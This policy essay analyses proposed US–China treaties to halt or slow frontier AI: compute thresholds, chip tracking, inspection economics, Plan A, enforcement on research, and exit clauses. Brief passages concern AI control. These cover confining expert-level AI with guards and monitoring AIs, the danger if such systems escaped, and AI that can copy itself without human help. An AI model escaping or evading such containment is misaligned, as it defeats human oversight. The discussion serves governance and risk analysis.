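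Both governments continue to compete. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Earlier in the autumn, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the network that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much for global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip controls to test the improvement in relations.

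Trump's remark describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the winner takes everything. Even if both governments came to see their situation as a trust dilemma instead, they would already be racing, and neither would gain by stopping first. They would have to slow down together, starting with a limit that each could catch the other breaking before the violation became dangerous.

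## The smallest agreement that could hold

An agreement between the United States and China would not by itself stop a signatory from cheating or an outsider from building the forbidden system, so the members would still have to prevent both. But they would have fewer rivals to stop, because each member that kept its word would no longer be one. They could also delay the remaining rivals for longer than any member could alone by combining their police, spies, chip factories and economic pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

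### Who has to join

A country has to be in the agreement if it could build the forbidden system before the agreement ends and the members could not safely stop it. The United States and China clearly qualify, since both have nuclear weapons and enough chips for very large training runs. To cut off everyone else's supply of chips, they would also need the main supplier states: Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan.

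Taiwan is a difficult case because China claims it and would not let it sign as a state. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept chip inspectors on similar terms.

How many other countries must join depends on how long the agreement has to last. These six governments might be enough for a two-year pause, since the next developer after China would need about that long to catch up. A halt of several decades would need almost every country, because training keeps getting cheaper. Scher and colleagues propose attracting other states with security and access to AI for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions on those that still refuse.

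MacAskill and Hadshar propose a joint AGI project run by democracies. A partial precedent is Intelsat, the satellite communications body that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. An American company held 61% of the votes at first, and the American share shrank as more countries joined. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing network in 1971. A democratic AGI project would similarly leave out China, so its members would share the gains of winning but would still be racing China.

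A joint project that included China could end the race. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) notes that a single project could choose its own balance between speed and safety. He adds that it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become powerful relative to any one member. Its members would still have to stop anyone else from starting a second project. Engineers from both countries would learn how to build the most advanced AI, so either government could leave with a head start.

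Middle powers could start an agreement without either superpower, but the nuclear precedent is discouraging. Finke counts 95 signatories to the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, and none of them has any. Middle powers have more leverage over AI, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop the supply of new chips. However, Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, and few governments would risk that protection to halt American companies. Middle powers are therefore more likely to write the rules and press the superpowers to adopt them than to enforce a halt themselves.

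### A treaty to halt large training runs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for a halt. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run it. Both countries would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that manages the details. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but only for thirty days.

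| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 operations or more, up to those limits | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site | Banned |

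On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a monitored run in writing. They would see the code and data and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models.

The limit on unmonitored chips is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations at full speed, and about five years at a more realistic 40% of full speed. But at that slower speed they could reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about six months. The chip limit therefore protects better against new models than against improvements to old ones.

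Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the treaty would allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the treaty's limit with three other proposals, one of which would ban runs above 10^25 operations and two above 10^27, which would have permitted Grok 4. The treaty's limit may be less strict than these comparisons suggest, because the Moonshot model that nearly matched Grok 4 four months later used less than a hundredth as much compute, at most five times the limit. If efficiency tripled each year, a legal run could reach the same level about eighteen months after that.

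This is why the treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make training harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress in one step.

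Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Only members could own large numbers of these chips, so a government that wanted them would have a reason to join. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that the United States and China slow AI down together without stopping it. The group calls this recommendation Plan A and built a scenario around it, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In the scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the main dates as an agreement in 2029, a pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and a restart in 2040.

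Under the plan described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would then find the existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models there, under a ceiling on capability that rose at the same rate in both countries. Other states would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but would have little say.

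During the pause, AI systems as capable as the best human experts would work on making superintelligence safe. Guards, network limits and other AI systems would keep them from escaping, so the plan does not require them to be trustworthy.

The two designs differ on where the danger starts. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because such a system could quickly produce something worse. Under Plan A, the members would deliberately build such AI and confine it. If the confinement failed, they would have built what a halt is supposed to prevent. The case for taking this risk is that an agreement may not survive the decades a halt would need. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

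### The chips that nobody finds

According to Alexander, Plan A's designers estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Public records do not yet support the first figure. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to their owners. They think further work would probably trace all but about a million, or 5%. Governments can do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records. But records help least with smuggled chips. Smuggled chips in China alone make up about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A would leave hidden.

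That share will shrink if the world makes far more chips before 2029, which would make a better percentage easier to achieve. But Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold each year from the end of 2025, it would be almost sixteen times as large three years later. If China then owned a tenth of that stock and hid 1.5% of its share, the hidden chips would be equivalent to nearly half a million of today's, several times what a large training run uses now.

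So a shortage of chips for one training run cannot explain the decade. The estimate must also assume that the secret project cannot get new chips, that its methods improve slowly, and that it needs far more compute than a current model does. The formula from the chapter on chips gives a rough idea of how slowly the methods must improve. Suppose decisive AI needs as much compute as all the world's chips supply today, and the secret project has a 67th of that.

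| Yearly gain in the secret project's efficiency | Time to decisive AI |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.8 years |
| 60 times | 1.0 year |

If decisive AI needed only a tenth as much compute, the first figure would fall to under five years. The claim is therefore plausible only if the agreement slows research a great deal. Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress, but it also makes research public so that nobody can conceal a dangerous breakthrough, and researchers on a secret project could read that work. *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open problems, calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess with "substantial uncertainty" and says that team members had different intuitions.

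### What inspectors could check

Most proposals start with chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues, work on the scale of frontier training is detectable. Koopmanschap and Barten divide monitoring into watching the chips inspectors know about, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones.

They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training needs fewer chips. A data centre with more than about 10,000 H100s needs a large cooling plant that looks out of place on a small building. A program that searched satellite images found every site of that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The last column below applies the treaty's limit, again assuming that chips run at 40% of full speed.

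| Size in H100s | What a satellite sees | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers or chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

A training run in a hidden shipping container could therefore break the treaty in less than a year. One such run would probably not produce anything dangerous with today's methods, because the limit includes a wide safety margin. But inspectors would need sales records, informants and spies to find the container. Electricity records would not help much, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power. If the owner tries to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out even secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

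Training might also move to computers that nobody thinks of as AI hardware. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, answers that the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and cites the plan's estimate that one frontier run would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could recruit that many secretly, although better algorithms would lower the number needed.

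Other parts of the system could start soon. Governments can station inspectors in data centres, count chips as they leave the few factories that make them, and switch off any chips they cannot monitor. It is harder to let chips do permitted work without revealing a company's or an army's secrets. Engineers would have to build devices that distinguish training from inference, report a chip's location and resist tampering by a state. Barnett writes that this technology has to advance beyond prototypes. Alexander estimates that Plan A's version is one to two years away. Until it is ready, the treaty would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access, which armies would be especially reluctant to grant.

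### How growing compute shortens the warning

Even good inspections may become inadequate over time. Gan, an economist, models a leader and a follower that both pause while still building data centres to serve customers. If one cheats, it can use those extra chips for training, so a later violation succeeds faster than an early one.

In Gan's example, the follower gets most of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower soon runs out of things to copy, so it needs twelve months to close a six-month gap. If compute doubles every six months, that time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and to 5.7 months after two. The other side has to discover the violation and respond within that time.

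Gan gives mutual restraint a value of 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1. A cheat that is caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating does not pay as long as

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so inspectors need to catch only about 32% of attempts. As the time to respond shrinks, however, they have to work faster to keep up that rate, and their work gets more expensive. After 18.9 months, it would use up everything the countries gain by not racing. Halving the expense would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Plan A's pause would last five years.

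Gan invented the values for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the same model the original leader would still finish first. If only finishing first mattered, a cheating follower would be much less dangerous.

A second implication is that although a 32% chance of being caught may deter a calculating government, 68% of the attempts that did occur would succeed. This is the more worrying implication for a halt meant to prevent extinction. Reducing the success rate to 10% would require inspections six times as intensive. In Gan's example, those inspections would cost more than three times what each country gains from cooperating, so governments would have to value safety far more highly than the example assumes.

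States could choose to limit compute growth, though. Scher and colleagues' treaty allows members to cap chip production, which would gain time. Plan A instead lets compute expand and tries to slow algorithmic progress, because a secret project could steal better methods more easily than new chips. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one supporter preferred to limit the chip supply tightly and put less effort into stopping algorithmic progress. He thought this might by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That estimate is optimistic unless algorithms improve much more slowly than they do now.

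### What governments could lose for good

A treaty might also come too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to, and judges how reversible each one is.

| Can governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need much less compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
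| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; effective distributed training; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war or a wider spread of power |
| Possible | Methods of fooling chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; unwillingness to enforce the rules |

Losses of control over knowledge and finished models are the hardest to reverse, because people can copy both. Most reversible losses are political. A government that refuses inspectors today can admit them after a frightening accident, but it cannot make everyone forget an algorithm. Political opposition therefore does lasting damage mainly through delay, because irreversible developments happen in the meantime.

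Some catastrophically dangerous models may be close. Barnett includes in this category any model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, even if it could not do much harm itself. METR found that AI caused most of a recent doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, which suggests that developers are approaching models of this kind. Once they have them, a treaty will have to cover inference as well as training. Barnett sees no clear signal by which governments could know that they had reached a point of no return.

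He advises acting early on measures that keep the option open. Governments could find out where chips are, keep chip-making in few places, require companies to report what their models can do, and pay for better monitoring technology. They could also encourage small users to rent chips in large data centres, where inspectors can find the chips, instead of buying their own. The American rule of November 2026 may work against this, since Chinese companies that cannot rent chips abroad have more reason to smuggle them. Governments could take all these steps without a treaty, and each step would make a treaty easier to enforce.

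### Whether anyone could enforce limits on research

Sceptics doubt that inspectors could police ideas, and Scher concedes that many useful experiments are too small to detect. He therefore proposes watching people and organisations too. He lists 28 methods, including interviews, AI systems that review a company's code, and resident auditors like those the United States has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Informants may be the most useful. The American financial regulator has paid its informants more than $2 billion since 2010, and a treaty could offer informants asylum for their families as well as money.

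Several of the precedents are weak. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. American intelligence agencies give their staff lie-detector tests, although scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable.

A ban could still work without catching everyone, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. The pace of algorithmic progress would then fall to between 10 and 32% of its earlier pace, under the square-root rule in Cotra's estimate. Methods that had been improving threefold a year would improve by only 12 to 41% a year, slowly enough that Plan A's hidden project would need more than a decade. If they had been improving sixtyfold, they would still improve 1.5- to 3.7-fold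 a year, and the project would probably need less than a decade. Automated researchers would weaken the ban further, because legal penalties would not deter them and a secret project could run many copies.

Critics of Plan A want to go further and stop researchers from sharing discoveries. One of the plan's authors replied that such a rule would also make it harder for the public to judge risks and for experts to check whether a model is safe. Another participant asked what would happen if two governments had inspectors in each other's laboratories and the inspectors found a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would then know the method, and either could use it in secret even if they kept it from everybody else.

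### War and concentrated power

A treaty that promises to stop outsiders may end in an attack on one of them. Scher and colleagues would use force only after other measures had failed, and a joint threat from the United States and China would make most governments give way first. Barnett adds that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI projects would probably be frightened enough to act against somebody else's. This argument is reasonable for weaker countries, but it does not help much if the United States or China cheats, because neither can safely bomb the other. In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is a return to the race, which also brings back the danger the agreement was supposed to remove.

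Joint control would also give two governments extraordinary power over everyone else. They would decide who could own advanced chips, which research was legal and when the limits would change. Other countries might reasonably see this as a cartel, and the authorities could use the monitoring to persecute scientists or political opponents. Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think the present course is worse, since the first superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They propose narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards.

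The mutual veto would stop either power from using the treaty alone against the other, but the two could still act together against third countries. A wider Executive Council would therefore be safer, although each new member with a veto would slow decisions. Around 2040, Plan A would also give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, once experts were very certain that the systems were safe. The governments would have to agree on what counted as certain.

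### How the agreement would end

Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found that none specifies what would show that it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly deal with members who want to leave early. This is a serious gap for AI, because a government that expects large benefits from the technology will want to know when it can resume development.

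A fixed end date is easy to check, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race. Governments could appoint a council of experts to decide, but might not accept its judgement. Requiring a year without serious accidents would encourage opponents of AI to cause an accident, and a safe record under the limits would not prove that AI would be safe without them.

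Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the limits by two years or let the limits end.

Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This clause is meant to let members respond if an outsider starts to catch up. But in Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so the remaining members would have to react almost as soon as they received notice. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

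The rule for what happens when members disagree may matter more than the notice period. Under Finke's plan, the limits lapse unless members agree to keep them, so a government that wanted to race could wait for them to expire. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the halt continues unless both the United States and China approve a change, so either could keep it going for decades. This gives better protection against superintelligence, but a government is less likely to sign a treaty that its rival can refuse to end.
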